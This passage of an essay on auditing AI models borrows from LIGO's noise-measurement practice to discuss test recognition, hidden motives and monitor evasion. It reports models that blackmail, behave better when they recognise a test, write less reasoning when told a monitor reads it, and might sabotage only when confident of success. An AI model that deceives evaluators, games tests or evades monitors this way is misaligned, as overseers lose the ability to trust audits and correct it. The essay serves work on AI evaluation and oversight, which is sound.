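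Auditors would then need to measure how strongly each disturbance affects behaviour, as physicists do with loudspeakers and magnetic coils. As a rough example, stated recognition in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment fell by 68 percentage points and blackmail rose by 7.2, or about 0.11 points for each point that recognition fell. If the same ratio held in another test, recognition in half the runs could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour by about 5 percentage points, so a reported rate of 0.1% would mean very little. The ratio will differ between models and scenarios, so auditors would have to measure it each time.

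OpenAI has already tried something like a veto. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This suggests that stated recognition doesn't explain the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

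Such a veto could also discard the misbehaviour that auditors are looking for, because a model with a hidden motive may have more reason to think about tests than an honest one. LIGO tests its channels with hardware injections, and auditors could similarly plant motives in models to check whether this changes the reading for test recognition. If it does, they shouldn't use that reading as a veto.

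### Noise does not adapt

The best argument against the comparison is that an AI model may change in response to the instruments that examine it, whereas installing a seismometer doesn't change how the ground shakes. If developers retrain a model whenever a monitor flags it, they may remove the misbehaviour or teach the model to avoid the monitor. Papers about monitoring can also end up in later models' training data. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write less.

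Physicists can use last month's glitches to predict next month's because the same processes produce both. But AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success. Auditors would then learn little from its good behavior under observation about what it would do when it expected sabotage to succeed. Adding instruments wouldn't necessarily help, since the model could wait for a situation where all of them are weak.

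The best reply is that adaptation makes motives easier to miss but doesn't cause more false alarms. Auditors can still measure how often their instruments flag clean models, provided they repeat the measurement for each new generation. If several instruments flag a model far more often than they flag clean ones, that is good evidence of a hidden motive, even if other models evade detection.

Developers can also limit adaptation by setting aside one instrument that they never use to train a model or choose between versions, and by keeping its details out of the training data. A developer can easily lose this protection by retraining a flagged model until the flag disappears, because the instrument then becomes part of the training.

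LIGO staff also had to consider an intelligent opponent when they asked whether an insider had planted the GW150914 signal. They couldn't completely rule this out, even with only a few suspects. Auditors of a capable model might have to consider deliberate deception in every audit.

I think the reply holds only for positive findings. Auditors can learn to recognise a strong sign of a hidden motive, but a model that passes every test could be harmless or could have adapted to the tests.
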